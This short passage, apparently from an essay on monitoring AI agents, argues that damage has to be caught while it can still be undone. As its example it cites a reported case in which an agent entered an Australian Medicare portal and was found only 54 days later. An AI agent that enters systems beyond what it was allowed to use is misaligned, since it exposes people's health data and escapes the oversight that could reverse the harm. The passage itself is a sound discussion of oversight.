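Someone also has to notice the damage while it can still be undone. OpenAI took 54 days to find that an agent had entered an Australian Medicare portal. If a company that keeps backups for 30 days took that long to notice a deletion, it would have no backup left with the deleted data.
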